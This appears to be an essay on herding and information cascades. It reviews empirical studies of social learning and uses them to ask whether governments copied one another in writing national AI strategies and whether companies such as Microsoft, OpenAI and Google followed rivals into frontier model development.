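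In everyday settings, researchers can sometimes control what people see others do. In an early case mentioned in a survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz (1969) had people stop on a New York pavement and stare upwards at nothing of interest. When one person did this, 4% of passers-by also stopped, and when fifteen did, 40% stopped. Since there was nothing to see, a common shock cannot explain the difference. The passers-by may have inferred that there was something worth looking at, or just disliked being the only ones who didn't look.

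Job applications can be used to study herding in decisions where more is at stake. An employer who sees that an applicant has been out of work for months may conclude that other employers have already turned her down. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to some 3,000 job postings in 100 American cities and randomly varied how long each applicant had been unemployed. The chance of being invited to interview fell with the length of unemployment, mostly during the first eight months.

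The decline in invitations was steeper in cities where jobs were easy to find. A long search reflects worse on an applicant when most people find work quickly, so employers seem to have been drawing inferences from other employers' apparent refusals. Concern that skills fade with time out of work would not explain the difference between cities, since skills should fade equally fast everywhere. The random assignment shows that the gap in employment caused the drop in invitations, and the comparison between cities suggests why.

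Researchers cannot randomly assign AI companies to enter a market, so studies of large decisions by firms have to start with what the firms did. *Fool's Gold* (Rao, Greve and Davis, 2001) examined how Wall Street analysts choose which companies to cover. Covering a company takes an analyst time and leaves a public record of forecasts, so it is a form of entry. Analysts were more likely to begin covering a company when their peers had recently done so. Those who joined after such a run tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were more likely than others to drop it later.

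The first finding alone would be weak evidence of herding, because good news about a company can attract many analysts at once. The overestimates and later exits are harder to explain if each analyst judged well independently. They fit people who count copied choices as separate evidence better than they fit a fully rational cascade, because rational followers know how little a run of choices reveals and should not be too optimistic on average. But exciting news that misled all the analysts at once could produce much the same pattern, and the researchers had no record of what the analysts believed before their peers acted.

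### Why choices alone are not enough

Outside the laboratory, an observer cannot tell whether a company entered despite disappointing trials or because of excellent ones. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant often refuse organs that earlier patients refused, which Bikhchandani and colleagues cite as an example of social learning. But a kidney that ten patients have turned down may be a poor one, and researchers have to rule that out before concluding that the eleventh patient refused it because the others did.

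Observers also tend to see only the decisions to enter. A company that enters a market announces it, while one that considers entering and decides against it usually says nothing. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, reproduced this in a laboratory by telling players how many others had invested but not how many had declined. If five companies enter, the public record can look the same whether six or sixty considered it, but only in the first case would the entries be strong evidence that entry was popular.

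Common shocks can also look like herding. Suppose each of a hundred companies plans to enter once AI models reach a score it has chosen on a public test, regardless of what the other companies do, and most of the chosen scores are near the middle of the range. If the models improve steadily, a few companies enter at first, then many, then the last few. In the early months, the number of companies already in the market predicts how many will enter next, as it might if they were copying each other.

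Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that it can be impossible to tell from data on groups why their members behave alike. Members may be responding to one another's behaviour or characteristics, or they may share the same circumstances. Manski compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them.

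Suppose that companies in an industry raise their average spending on AI from $20 million to $40 million. They may all have read the same news and separately decided to add $20 million. Alternatively, the news alone may have led each company to add only $10 million, and each may also add 50 cents for every extra dollar that the average company spends. Half of the $20 million average increase is $10 million, so each company again adds $20 million in total. The averages are identical in the two cases, but in the second, imitation has doubled the effect of the news. More data on average spending would not distinguish the two cases, because the average is made up of the same decisions that it is supposed to explain.

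### What field methods can recover

One way to distinguish herding from a shared reaction to news is to find a natural experiment, an event that pushes one company to enter or leave for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects. A regional subsidy or a founder's sudden death might do this. If other companies then change their plans, the first company's move probably caused the change, because no common news about the technology could have prompted both.

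Knowing what caused a company to enter doesn't reveal its motive, but some events narrow it down. A company that follows a subsidised competitor is more likely to be acting defensively, while one that follows a company in an unrelated market is more likely to be learning. Few events separate the two motives this clearly. A government may offer the subsidy because it has heard good things about AI, in which case the subsidy also gives other companies information about AI.

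Researchers who have dates but no such event often use event-history models, which estimate the chance that an actor who hasn't yet moved will do so in the next period. Suppose that each year 20% of the remaining companies enter if a direct competitor has already entered, compared with 10% of the others. The model would estimate that a competitor's entry doubles the rate. These models have the advantage of using data on companies that never enter as well as those that do, and they can compare different kinds of predecessor, such as competitors, neighbours and prestigious firms.

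These models can account for news that reaches everyone in a given year by comparing companies only within the same year, but they can't account as easily for news that reaches only some companies. Direct competitors have similar customers and suppliers, so they may hear of the same opportunity months before other companies do. The doubled rate would then reflect this shared news rather than influence. Even if it did reflect influence, the rate alone could not show whether companies had learned from their competitors' entries or been frightened by them.

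Researchers can detect learning more easily by studying surprises, because only unexpected choices should change the beliefs of people who are learning from others. Knight and Schiff (2010), in *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, used daily polls from the 2004 Democratic contest in the United States, in which states voted one after another. John Kerry won early states that people had expected Howard Dean to win, and Kerry's support then rose in states that had yet to vote. Knight and Schiff estimated that early voters had up to five times as much influence on the outcome as late ones. A similar study of companies could compare how they respond to a rival's expected and unexpected entries. Companies that enter defensively, by contrast with those that learn from rivals, may move as soon as they expect a rival to enter, so the rival's announcement may have no visible effect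 on them.

A structural estimate assumes a complete model of how people decide, then finds the parameter values that best fit the data. Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, did this with a year of trades in one company's shares, Ashland's, from 1995. In their model, informed traders know that something has happened to change the share's value, but the dealer who sets the price isn't sure. The price therefore responds too slowly to early purchases, and a trader with mildly bad news may reasonably buy because others have bought. They estimated that, on average, 2% of traders herded by buying and 4% by selling, and that herding moved prices away from the level justified by all the available information by about 4% of the share's expected value.

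This method can estimate how often traders went against their own information, which nobody observed, but only because the model specifies what that information was like and why traders might ignore it. If some traders were copying others to protect their reputations, the estimate would misclassify them. The method also needs many similar decisions. An active share can trade hundreds of times a week, but only a few companies have decided whether to build frontier models, and each decision had unusual features.

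Alevy and colleagues cite a complaint by Bikhchandani and Sharma that many field tests of herding have no direct link to the theories they are supposed to test. For example, a researcher might find that investors bought the same shares and call it herding without identifying the mechanism. Writing down in advance what each explanation predicts helps avoid this problem.

### What each explanation predicts

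| Explanation | Internal documents | Effect of order | New public information | A rival's exit | Similarity of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Own evidence is weak or unfavourable; rivals' choices appear as evidence that entry will pay | The first few entries matter most | Modest bad news can stop further entry, unless people have counted copied choices as separate evidence | Others become more pessimistic if they think the rival learned something | The visible choice is the same; hidden details may differ |
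| Defensive entry | Estimates of customers or influence lost by staying out | Close competitors matter most, even before they enter | Bad news matters if it makes rivals less threatening | The pressure eases, whatever the reason for the exit | Actors aim at the same customers or goals, perhaps by different methods |
| Reputational herding | Private doubts; concern about failing alone | Later movers copy; the first relies on her own information | Doubters wait until they can leave without standing out | Others have cover to leave | Choices stay close to those of respected peers |
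| Legitimacy | Comparisons with admired organisations; few estimates of returns | Pressure grows as adoption becomes normal | News about returns has little effect; a change in what audiences expect has more | Little effect, unless the rival is a model for others | Headings and wording are alike, and announcements outrun spending |
| Common shock | The case for entry cites the news and predates rivals' moves | None, once the date of the news is known | Everyone responds at about the same time | None, unless the exit reveals news | Plans resemble one another where the news points the same way |

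No single column is enough to identify why a company followed its rivals. Similar content is particularly weak evidence, because two organisations may have hired the same consultants or faced the same technical limits. A rival's exit can lead others to leave if they were learning from it, if they were using its example to avoid blame, or if they no longer need to defend themselves against it. The reason for the exit helps distinguish these motives. If the rival left because its main lender failed, companies that had been learning from it have little reason to change their view of AI, but those that had entered defensively have one fewer competitor to worry about.

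The predictions about timing are also less firm than they look, because companies with half-built data centres may continue for a while under any of the five explanations, so their next large commitment is a better test of those explanations than their most recent one.

More than one explanation can also apply at once, as with the board that entered only because of good news and competition combined, so the table is most useful for ruling explanations out. If a company approved its plans before any rival moved, and did not expect one to, then neither learning from a rival nor fear of one can explain its decision.

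### Forecasts made before and after a rival moved

The strongest evidence would be private forecasts that a company recorded shortly before and shortly after a rival's move. Explanations given later are less reliable, because directors may remember a success as the result of their own judgement and a failure as the result of a belief the whole industry shared. Minutes and strategy papers are more reliable than later explanations, but people often write them to support a decision already made.

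Researchers would need at least two estimates from the company, the probability that the technology will pay off and what the company would lose if a rival had it and the company did not. In the example of the board with disappointing trials, the probability was 30%. If it rose to 50% after a rival entered and nothing else had changed, the board had learned from the rival. If it stayed at 30% but the board's estimate of lost business rose enough to justify entry, the board entered defensively. If neither estimate changed and the board entered anyway, reputation, legitimacy or pressure from investors would be a more plausible explanation. If the probability had already reached 70% before the rival announced anything, the board was probably judging for itself or responding to earlier news.

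A company's earlier forecast of whether its rival would enter would also be useful. A company that had put the chance at 90% should learn little when the rival enters, and may have started defensive spending months before.

These records would still need a comparison. If a new model impresses everyone on Monday and a rival commits billions on Wednesday, a forecast that rises by Friday could reflect either event. Two kinds of forecast would help separate the effects: those made on Tuesday, and those from people who had seen the model but had not heard about the rival's decision, such as engineers consulted before the announcement.

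In a laboratory experiment, Çelen and Kariv showed each player the earlier choices and asked her, before she received her own signal, how favourable it would have to be for her to choose one option over the other. Her answer showed whether any signal could have changed her choice, and so whether she was in a cascade or merely part of a herd. A board could create the same kind of record by writing down, before its engineers report, which trial results would lead it to stay out of the race.

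## Did governments copy one another when they wrote national AI strategies?

No government seems to have published a record of how other countries' AI strategies influenced its own. Researchers have had to rely on publication dates, the texts of the strategies and, in a few countries, what they saw while committees were drafting.

### Ninety-five strategies in nine years

Most researchers regard the plan that Canada published in March 2017 as the first national AI strategy. China and Finland followed within the year. The United States had already published a plan for AI research in 2016, and *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (Radu, 2021) notes that South Korea released a plan for a single sector a year before Canada's.

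France published its strategy in March 2018, and Germany and India published theirs later that year. In December 2018 the European Union presented a coordinated plan in which it called on every member state to write a national strategy. The United States launched its American AI Initiative in February 2019 and updated its research plan the same year.

The fullest count comes from Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched 205 countries and territories for documents that dealt only with AI and covered the whole country. By the end of 2025, 95 had a strategy, 30 more were writing one, and in another five the government had called for one. Faveri and Bhasin then analysed the 74 texts that they could obtain in English:

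| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies published | 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

This tally leaves out countries whose strategies couldn't be read, and it counts an updated strategy as a new one. The figures for countries are more complete. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had a strategy, rising to 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025.

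Other totals are lower, partly because researchers disagree about what a national strategy is. Radu counted more than 80 by mid-2025, while *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), counted over 75. The lists differ on Uganda, for example. *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) names it as one of only two countries in sub-Saharan Africa with a strategy, but Faveri and Bhasin place it among those that have only called for one.

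Radu's *The second generation of national AI strategies* lists eight governments that published updated strategies between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By 2025 most major economies had revised their strategies or were revising them. According to Faveri and Bhasin, the newer plans give more weight to computing power, national control of data, safety and skilled workers. The EU's plans now include "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported.

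### What the dates can show

Governments could have written strategies in waves without copying one another if they were reacting to the same events. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, and South Korea's first plan dates from about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the number of strategies in the tally doubled from 6 in 2023 to 12 in 2024.

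The figures for countries are weaker evidence of a ChatGPT effect. From 2017 to 2020, an average of about 6.6% of the countries that still had no strategy published one each year. The rate was 6.3% in 2021 and 2022, and 7.1% from 2023 to 2025. If ChatGPT prompted more countries to publish a first strategy, the effect was small, and much of the jump in 2024 may have come from updates to existing strategies or from which texts were available in English.

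A steady rate also fits poorly with the simplest account of copying. If each new strategy made the remaining governments more likely to write one, the rate should have risen over time. But the countries best prepared to write a strategy probably wrote theirs first. Those left in 2023 had fewer specialists and smaller technology industries, so growing pressure from other countries' examples might have only kept the rate from falling.

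An event-history study could try to separate these effects by comparing countries with similar incomes and industries in the same year, but nobody seems to have published one on national AI strategies. The nearest equivalent is by Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), who studied how national cybersecurity strategies spread between 1999 and 2018. They compared several explanations, including common culture and language, and found the strongest support for the influence of international organisations, particularly alliances.

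That result may not carry over to AI. Allies have a special interest in each other's cybersecurity because they share secrets and networks, so one careless government can expose the rest. The result also doesn't show whether the allies pressed one another to act, offered advice or simply read each other's documents. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) criticizes the method more broadly, arguing that event-history models help to explain how particular policies reached particular American states but reveal little about what drives diffusion in general.

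### Four ways a strategy can spread

Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms of policy diffusion: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. Each would leave different evidence in the files of a ministry that wrote its strategy after neighbouring countries had written theirs.

A ministry was learning if another country's experience changed its view of what a strategy would achieve. In that case, its files should contain evaluations of foreign programmes, and its own plan should leave out whatever had failed elsewhere. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a deliberate study by the Dutch institute Clingendael, examines the United Kingdom, Denmark, France, Singapore and other leading countries for ideas that the Netherlands could use.

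However, a government can decide for itself that it needs a strategy and then study France's for ideas. The cascade models concern the earlier decision about whether to act at all. The first governments to follow had almost no results to learn from when they made that decision. Even in 2025, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya considered most AI strategies too recent to offer many lessons about implementation, and suggested learning from older policies on broadband and digital identification instead.

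Competition means that another country's policy threatens to take something away, such as researchers or investment. Of the four, it is the closest to defensive entry. If competition drove a strategy, the ministry's files should contain estimates of what the country would lose to particular rivals, and the ministry should have reacted faster to an economic competitor than to a distant country with a similar plan.

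A government that emulates others adopts a policy because respectable governments have it. This is the same as seeking legitimacy, and its signs are listed in the earlier table of predictions: familiar headings, admiring references to prestigious countries, and more ceremony than funding.

Coercion covers demands from a lender, a powerful state or a regional body. Few international organisations can order a country to write an AI strategy, so "encouragement" is often a better word. They can set a deadline, pay for advisers or supply a template. If governments wrote strategies in response to such pressure, the record should include correspondence or a contract, and publication dates should cluster after the request.

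Dates and similar wording are not enough to tell the four mechanisms apart. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, treats such patterns only as hints. Identifying a mechanism requires evidence of a connection between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network or the drafters' account of their decisions.

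### Deadlines and templates

Evidence that national strategies were connected is easiest to find where governments were encouraged to write them. The EU's December 2018 plan required member states to have national strategies by mid-2019, according to *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026). The member states missed that target, but many started work, and 2019 had the highest count of any year in the tally. By the end of 2025, all 27 members were on Faveri and Bhasin's list of countries with a strategy, compared with fewer than 40% of the other countries and territories.

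The request can't account for all of that gap. EU members are richer than most countries, and Germany, France and Finland had strategies before the plan came out or at about the same time. Norway, Iceland and Switzerland wrote strategies even though they are outside the EU. The request probably had more effect on when the slower members published than on whether they published at all.

Drafters could also turn to international organisations for help with what to include. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on the areas that AI strategies covered. Bucher and colleagues observe that many governments wrote their strategies afterwards, though that alone doesn't show that the report prompted them to.

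Bjurman Bergman and Appaya go further in the World Bank's handbook, dividing the work into seven modules and supplying sample terms of reference for a task force, guides for interviews and workshops, and a publicity template. They suggest that some countries could include AI in a broader digital plan instead of writing a separate national AI strategy. But they warn that countries that delay adopting AI may find it harder to create jobs, which gives a hesitant ministry a reason to hurry.

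Consultants offer similar help. BCG's *Framing a National AI Strategy with ASPIRE* draws on a review of about 50 existing strategies and sorts countries into three types: those that mainly want to use AI to improve their economies and public services, those that specialise, and those that aim to lead the industry. BCG's *Building Blocks for National AI Strategy and Implementation* describes the firm's work with Japan's aid agency, which helps partner countries design national strategies.

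Advice of this kind can make strategies more alike even if no government copies another. It can also exaggerate how many governments reached a conclusion independently. The World Bank's building blocks, for example, are the most common areas of focus in more than 30 strategies. Suppose 30 strategies have a chapter on start-ups because ten governments thought the chapter was useful and 20 copied them. An adviser who counts chapters will find 30 governments in favour and recommend the chapter to the next client. The adviser will have made the mistake Eyster and Rabin described, treating copied choices as separate evidence.

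Governments with few specialists of their own may copy the most. In 2023 Singh and colleagues counted two strategies in sub-Saharan Africa, and Faveri and Bhasin list about 15 by the end of 2025. They compared national strategies with regional ones from the EU, the African Union, and the Nordic and Baltic countries, and found the closest match in Africa. They suggest that African governments relied on the African Union's document because they had limited capacity to develop policy themselves.

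That is plausible, but ChatGPT also appeared during this period, and UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank were offering to help. Comparing texts can't show which of these led a government to start writing a strategy. A close match also doesn't show who borrowed from whom, because a regional strategy can take ideas from earlier national ones.

A country can get outside help with its strategy and still use local judgement. Nigeria's government worked with local and international organisations, but the draft came from a four-day workshop with more than 120 participants, including researchers, companies and civil society representatives.

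### What the texts have in common

Faveri and Bhasin recorded which goals, methods and principles were present in each of the 74 texts. Support for national AI research appears in 71 texts and ethical use of AI in 68. Agreement is much weaker on human rights, which only 23 include among their goals, and on public consultation, which fewer than 30 encourage.

Faveri and Bhasin describe the agreement on research and ethics as strong convergence, and think it accelerated after 2020. But they define convergence as countries moving towards a common point from different starting positions. If only three of the 74 texts lack support for research, at least 23 of the 26 published by the end of 2019 must have included it. The strategies were therefore alike in supporting research almost from the beginning, and later ones could not have converged much further. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that they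 identified what converged and when, but that the causes remain underexplored.

Almost any ministry would think of supporting research, so two ministries working independently would probably both include it in their strategies. A shared feature is better evidence of copying if it is arbitrary or suits one of the countries badly.

In *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, Kerry and Mishra (2026) argue that many plans try to reproduce the same package of chips, computing power, large models and regulation, although the countries' AI industries are very different. Estonia's is unusually strong in digital government and health, while Brazil's is active in farming and logistics. A government that learned carefully from others would adapt its plan to its own economy, so an ill-fitting package suggests emulation. But Kerry and Mishra don't measure how many plans have this fault,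 and a plan might not match local industry because the government has a good reason to fund what local investors neglect.

Singh and colleagues looked for shared wording in 54 national plans using topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The countries formed recognisable clusters: the EU, East Asia, a Latin American group that included Spain, and a group under British influence. They describe some of the plans' content as borrowed, such as the language on inclusion and diversity that many EU members took from the EU's own plan, and some as original, such as India's policies for start-ups and Germany's for its medium-sized firms.

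Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, found no such blocs. They scored the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, growth and public services. France and Germany were grouped with Saudi Arabia. Italy and Sweden were with the United States, and China was with India and Japan.

Both results could be right. Topic modelling depends on vocabulary, whereas Antoine and Chalmers used a method that can treat two texts as similar even if they use different words. Neighbouring governments may have borrowed each other's phrases, or those of a regional body, and then decided for themselves what to emphasise. *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, a study of the Nordic countries based on documents and interviews, fits this reading. The EU's way of discussing AI had entered public documents throughout the region, but some countries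 took up much more of it than others. The two sets of strategies also date from different years, so regional clusters may have existed in 2023 and since broken up.

The early strategies also differed. In the 2021 study, Radu compared 12 that were available in English by February 2019 and dealt only with AI. They came out one after another, so later drafters could have read the earlier strategies. Yet Canada concentrated on academic excellence, South Korea on skills and Germany on technological sovereignty. Finland emphasised education for the whole population and AI services for public administration. France chose four sectors and deliberately left banking and insurance to private companies.

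Countries also drafted their strategies in different ways. France gave the job to one person and Finland to a group of experts, while South Korea's committee had 25 members from the private sector and five officials. With so many industry representatives involved, some ideas may have spread between countries through companies rather than governments.

Radu's later comparison of 25 countries, which covers eight topics from public funding and regulation to the environment, shows a similar mixture. Governments share an emphasis on research and computing infrastructure but vary widely in how they encourage businesses to buy and use AI. Some offer elaborate subsidies, tax credits or purchasing rules, while others barely mention them. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) traces such differences among the largest powers partly to history. It argues that the United States, China and the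 EU have different ideas about their identity and the government's role in technology, and that their AI policies reflect these ideas.

Different priorities are good evidence that governments didn't copy the contents of one another's strategies wholesale, but weaker evidence that each decided independently to write one. A minister might commission a strategy only because every neighbouring country has one, and then fill it with plans that suit local farmers. That minister would still be herding by Bikhchandani and Sharma's test, even though the contents were original.

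Copying would count as an information cascade only if governments took other countries' strategies as evidence that a strategy is worth having, and that evidence outweighed their own officials' views. None of these studies records what officials believed before and after a neighbour published a strategy, so they can't show whether this happened. A cascade is less likely because strategies are so easy to publish that other governments can infer little from them.

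### Talk of a race

Many strategies contain warnings about falling behind, but these warnings are not enough to show that competition led governments to write them. Bucher and colleagues analysed 22 European strategies, conducted three interviews and spent six months observing three committees that were drafting strategies. They found that the texts combine fear and anxiety with hope to make action seem urgent. They also cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany portray AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, with international competition as a recurring theme.

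But the interviews and observations also indicated that drafters used rhetoric deliberately to win over the public and other officials, so race language is a poor guide to why a government acted. A technology minister who wants money from the treasury has a reason to warn about foreign rivals whether or not she is worried about them. Similarly, Singh and colleagues call national plans "performative" because governments write them partly for an international audience.

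A national AI strategy might influence what other governments do next. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on industrial policy, argues that national AI policies have largely served to reinforce the idea that AI is important enough to deserve government strategies and spending. If so, each new strategy makes the next one easier to justify, even if nobody learns anything about the technology from it.

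It is hard to establish how many governments say they want to win, because studies have measured different things. Faveri and Bhasin recorded the goal "Become an AI Leader" in 59 of their 74 texts, while Radu found that only a minority of countries state explicit ambitions to lead. Faveri and Bhasin's category is broad, with subheadings for innovation, sustainability, international cooperation and regional leadership. Radu was discussing technical standards and domestic hardware, where most countries are content to follow existing international standards.

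In the 12 early strategies Radu studied, China, the United Kingdom and the United States spoke of leading the world, and only China, France and the United States referred to military interests. National security is a goal in just 15 of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 texts, though they note that governments may put security plans in separate defence strategies. On the published evidence, most governments were more interested in economic growth than in an arms race.

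### Announcing a strategy and paying for one

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI from Stanford University, cautions that a count of strategies measures what governments intend and not what they have done. Its spending figures show how far apart the two can be. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France had all published plans for AI by the end of 2018, but their later commitments were very different:

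| Country | Public spending on AI, 2013–2024 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants | about $60 |
| United Kingdom | $1.6 billion in contracts | about $23 |
| Germany | $505 million in contracts | about $6 |
| France | $320 million in contracts | about $5 |

The American figure includes grants and the European ones don't, so they are only roughly comparable. France may also support AI outside contracts, such as through the budgets of public research institutes. Even so, the British government signed contracts worth about five times as much per resident as the French government did, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the dates of their strategies.

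The spending also came later than the announcements. Germany published its strategy in 2018, but about 40% of its contract spending over the 12 years fell in 2024 alone. In the United Kingdom, 2024 accounted for 28%. Whatever prompted these governments to write their strategies, any spending in response to rivals or to new evidence about AI came mostly after ChatGPT's release.

Computing power is spread unevenly as well. Stanford HAI counts the AI supercomputers that governments own or share with companies. In 2025 China had 85. Europe and Central Asia had 44, up from 3 in 2018, largely because European countries built them through a joint programme. North America had 41, Latin America and the Caribbean 8, the Middle East and North Africa 3, and South Asia 2. These counts don't reflect differences in the machines' size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing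 capacity.

Most public spending is tiny next to the companies' budgets. All the European contracts in Stanford HAI's data come to about $3.7 billion over 12 years. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reached that amount every three and a half days in 2025. The seven planned gigafactories would be a much larger commitment, but their total cost of about €30 billion is only around a tenth of what the five companies spent that year.

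Similar AI projects can appear in many countries because the same few suppliers plan to sell to all of them, so a new data centre does not always show that the local government has made a costly choice. OpenAI has extended Stargate, its data centre project, through partnerships in countries including the United Arab Emirates, India, Norway and Argentina. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, builds what it calls "AI factories" with domestic telecommunications companies. In March 2025 it agreed to supply one in partnership with Cassava Technologies, a firm founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire.

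Most national strategies are therefore not entries into a race to build frontier models. In its 2024 strategy Jamaica stressed teaching its citizens digital skills, and Bangladesh and Israel described automation as a way to improve public services. Governments like these are preparing to use AI, and they lose nothing if another country prepares faster. They may even gain, since they can buy better products and learn from the other country's mistakes. Counting every strategy as an entry would raise the number of competitors from a few countries to 95 and make herding look far more common than the evidence warrants.

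China and the United States are much clearer cases of entry, because they have stated an aim to lead and have also paid for research and computing power. The EU may join them if it builds the gigafactories. Because there are so few entrants, the spread of strategy documents to dozens of other countries is very little evidence of why these governments entered. It would be more useful to know when each one committed large sums, what its officials then expected the technology to do, and how much they expected rivals to spend.

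## Did companies copy one another when they entered frontier model development?

Companies rarely publish their reasons for entering a market, but Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft and the American government's antitrust case against Google have made some of those reasons public. The documents include emails in which executives gave their views on AI before and after a rival moved. Such emails can show whether executives were learning from the rival or were afraid of it. The documents cover only a few companies, and lawyers chose them. GeekWire, whose reporters went through more than 200 documents in Musk's case, describes the latest filings as a partial record selected to support his claims.

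### OpenAI's founders and Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two men and a group of researchers launched OpenAI that December.

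Altman already expected somebody to build AI and cared about who that would be. He did not treat Google's investment as evidence that AI was worth building. His reasoning is closer to defensive entry, except that he wanted to avoid a loss to the world rather than a loss of company sales.

Rivals' spending also influenced how OpenAI presented itself. Shortly before the launch, Musk told co-founder Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually contributed an estimated $38 million to $44 million, according to GeekWire's report from the trial.

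By February 2016 Musk thought the chance of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, building general AI would probably pass 10% within two or three years, given its resources. He added that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied, based on his own assessment of the science, that nobody could build such a system yet because key ideas were missing, and that large computing clusters mattered less than good researchers. The founders therefore reacted to a rival's progress when deciding how urgently to act, but they did not take their technical views from that rival.

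### Microsoft before and after 2019

Microsoft first wanted OpenAI as a customer. Hours after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, chief executive Satya Nadella saw Amazon's cloud business among the donors and asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. OpenAI moved to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the following year. An internal presentation had listed prestige for Azure and a new audience of developers as benefits. These were good reasons to win a customer, but they were little evidence of the value of frontier models.

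In August 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for far more computing power to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives declined because they thought it would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google for that project. The discussion continued into January 2018. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure on the way out. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reported on these emails when they came out at the trial. Microsoft's executives had a low opinion of the technology, and fear of a competitor alone did not lead them to commit large sums.

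By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that became a court exhibit, he told Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they competed to produce impressive game-playing systems. Google had used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce.

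One of them was BERT. Microsoft had the design, but it took about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google used the time to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Google Search had just improved by ten percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and he was "very, very worried". Nadella copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and wrote that the email explained why he wanted to invest. The next month, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

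Scott had known for years that Google was spending heavily on AI, but this had not persuaded him. He changed his mind after he saw Google's results and his own engineers failed to match them quickly. He learned from this both that large language models improved products and that Google had them first. Microsoft therefore had two reasons to invest, like the software company's board that needed both good news and competition before it would enter. Microsoft would probably not have invested in 2019 without Google, so this was herding in the broad sense of Bikhchandani and Sharma's test. It was not a cascade, because Microsoft based its decision partly on its own evidence.

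The executives also used their own judgement about what to back. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models. Years after the choice had proved successful, Nadella testified that he and Scott picked OpenAI because they found its work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI, another $10 billion, in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. The companies had been negotiating since the previous summer, so the timing alone doesn't show that Microsoft was reacting to ChatGPT. Nadella feared his own partner as well as his competitors. In April 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had hired Microsoft to supply software for its personal computers and then lost control of the market.

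A memo to Microsoft's board that January projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the investment would have been worth making, ignoring interest, at any chance of success above about one in seven. A board with that projection could invest without copying other companies or being confident of success.

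### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known reaction in the industry. Managers declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to build competing products, according to a New York Times report summarised in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai confirmed the pressure inside the company and credited OpenAI with launching its chatbot first.

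Google had already been in frontier development for years, so it did not enter in response to OpenAI. Bard, the chatbot it announced in February 2023, ran on LaMDA, a language model it had already built (Fortune, 2023). Google did become more willing to release a product, and it put more people to work on one. Its engineers knew what such a model could do, but they could not have known that ChatGPT would reach 100 million users within two months. Google learned this from its rival's results, which also threatened its search business.

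Goldman (2025) reported that Altman had sounded the alarm inside OpenAI over Google's Gemini 3 model, three years after OpenAI had alarmed Google. Companies that are already competing seem to respond mostly to what rivals' products can do.

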